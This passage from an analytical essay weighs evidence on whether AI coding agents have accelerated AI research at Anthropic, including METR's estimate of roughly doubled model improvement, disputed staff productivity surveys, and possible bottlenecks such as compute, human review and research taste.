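OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that its agents had needed human help on over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In an essay that month, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, improvements in coding have not carried over to OpenAI's research as quickly as the boldest version of the argument predicts.

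### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. According to figures it cites, GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. The amount of useful software being produced probably did not grow 14-fold as well.

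Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still thinks the eightfold figure is very informative. He argues that coding agents have more than doubled the average Anthropic researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A simple version of this reasoning uses the earlier production function, with code and all other work as the inputs and σ at 1. If code has a weight of w and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^w, which is about 2.8 when w is 1/2 and 2 when w is 1/3.

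Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and his proviso is doubtful. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same. But the company wouldn't have had an engineer spend four years on this, so it gained less than four years' worth of research.

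Staff estimates of their own output are even less certain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), in a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess of about 1.55 times for research work as a whole and 1.75 times for its engineering part.

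The estimates have kept rising. By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers came partly from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

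### Whether the models are improving faster

The argument from engineering predicts faster progress in AI, so the rate at which models improve is a better test of it than staff output. Until November 2026, the public evidence for a large acceleration was thin. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that it had already passed that point. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which tracks the best models from any company, was rising at about the same pace as it had since 2024.

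A new way of training can speed up AI progress without any automation of engineering, as an earlier acceleration shows. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning on three of four measures of capability, with no acceleration on the fourth. The faster trend began when labs made several changes at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. People at the labs were still writing most of the code then.

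The November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the first detailed outside look at one lab's pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They took no payment for the work.

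METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the measurement behind this estimate. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

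METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of it as of October 2026, though it says other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps them with research and seldom contributes on its own. So AI seems to have had a large effect on the pace even though people still direct the work, much as in Anthropic's conservative scenario.

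### How firm the doubling is

Much of the difference from the public trend comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks these internal models rule out a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, which is how someone could read the public models alone. Anthropic's own estimate, in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, was 1.7 times, and METR's is higher because it includes newer internal models.

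The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, which would show in its own scores but not in those of the best models overall.

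A doubling of the overall pace would require an even larger change in algorithmic progress if training compute kept growing as before. Suppose that an index score rises with the logarithm of effective compute, that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and that better methods used to add a threefold gain. Compute then accounted for about 58% of the old pace and methods for 42%. If the overall pace is now v times the old one, methods are improving

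m = (v − 0.58) / 0.42

times as fast as before. At v = 1.9, this is 3.1 times. Methods would then make training about 30 times as efficient every year, where they used to make it three times as efficient.

That is hard to believe. The figures of 4.5 and 3 are for the whole industry and may not apply to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that the index may also exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. The earlier growth that METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. At v = 1.3, the low end of METR's range, methods would be improving only 1.7 times as fast as before, or sixfold to sevenfold a year.

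Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but the public is left relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

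I would still give the report more weight than the public index when judging Anthropic's pace, because METR could see models that aren't in the index. The report is much weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

### Why progress has grown less than the code

Even if progress has doubled, it has grown much less than the amount of code, which is up eightfold, or than staff's own output, which they believe is up twelvefold. Scarce research taste could explain the gap, but so could scarce compute, slow review or inflated measures. These figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because any of them could lead to the same doubling.

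A doubling of a lab's research output could have several explanations. Its staff may have become 16 times as productive while compute stayed fixed. This would double output if labour had a quarter of the weight in the production function, compute had the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) were 1, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. Or agents may do half of the work instantly while people take as long as ever over the other half, which could be choosing experiments or reviewing code. Or the staff may be only twice as productive, with nothing else holding them back, and overestimate the gain.

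These explanations predict different things inside a lab:

| Explanation | What one would see | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce taste | Agents finish many experiments, but few of the results change the lab's plans | Better choices of what to study |
| Scarce compute | Worthwhile experiments wait for chips | More chips for the same staff |
| Slow review | Finished code and results wait for people | More reviewers, or automatic review that people can trust |
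| Inflated measures | Projects with AI finish little sooner than similar projects without it | None of the above |

Anthropic's published data best fit the explanation that human review is slow, since its agents spend most of their session time waiting for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. But an idle agent costs little, so staff may start several and leave them waiting while deciding what to do next or while a training run finishes. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what people were doing while the agents waited.

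METR's findings make the extreme forms of two of the explanations less likely. If AI caused most of a near doubling in pace, the gains that staff report can't be wholly imaginary, and it is hard to see how extra labour could be useless without extra chips. But compute could still limit the pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from the compute available for experiments, and Anthropic's total spending on compute nearly quadrupled in a year. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion.

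Outsiders can partly check whether compute is scarce by looking at its price. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that rapidly improving algorithms should make each chip more valuable and so raise the price of computing power, and he saw some sign that prices were rising. But prices also rise when customers want to run more AI models, so a rise wouldn't show that research is short of chips.

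Most of the evidence that taste is scarce comes from outside the labs. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers had money left over and no trouble with their code, so neither a tight budget nor slow engineering explains their failure. At Anthropic, people make the larger choices, and their taste might be good enough to keep all the agents usefully busy, but nobody has measured how many good directions they can supply.

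A lab could test what limits its progress by giving some randomly chosen teams extra chips, others extra reviewers, and others a day each week with its best researchers to decide which experiments to run. If compute is the main limit, the teams with extra chips should make the most progress. If research taste is the main limit, the teams with better advice should. To test whether its measures of productivity are inflated, the lab could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without agents, then compare how long the projects take and how useful the results are to people who don't know which team produced them.

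McCandlish says that Anthropic will soon publish its own analysis of its pace. Outsiders would learn more from how long experiments wait for chips and finished work waits for review, measured before and after a new model arrives, than from another count of lines of code.
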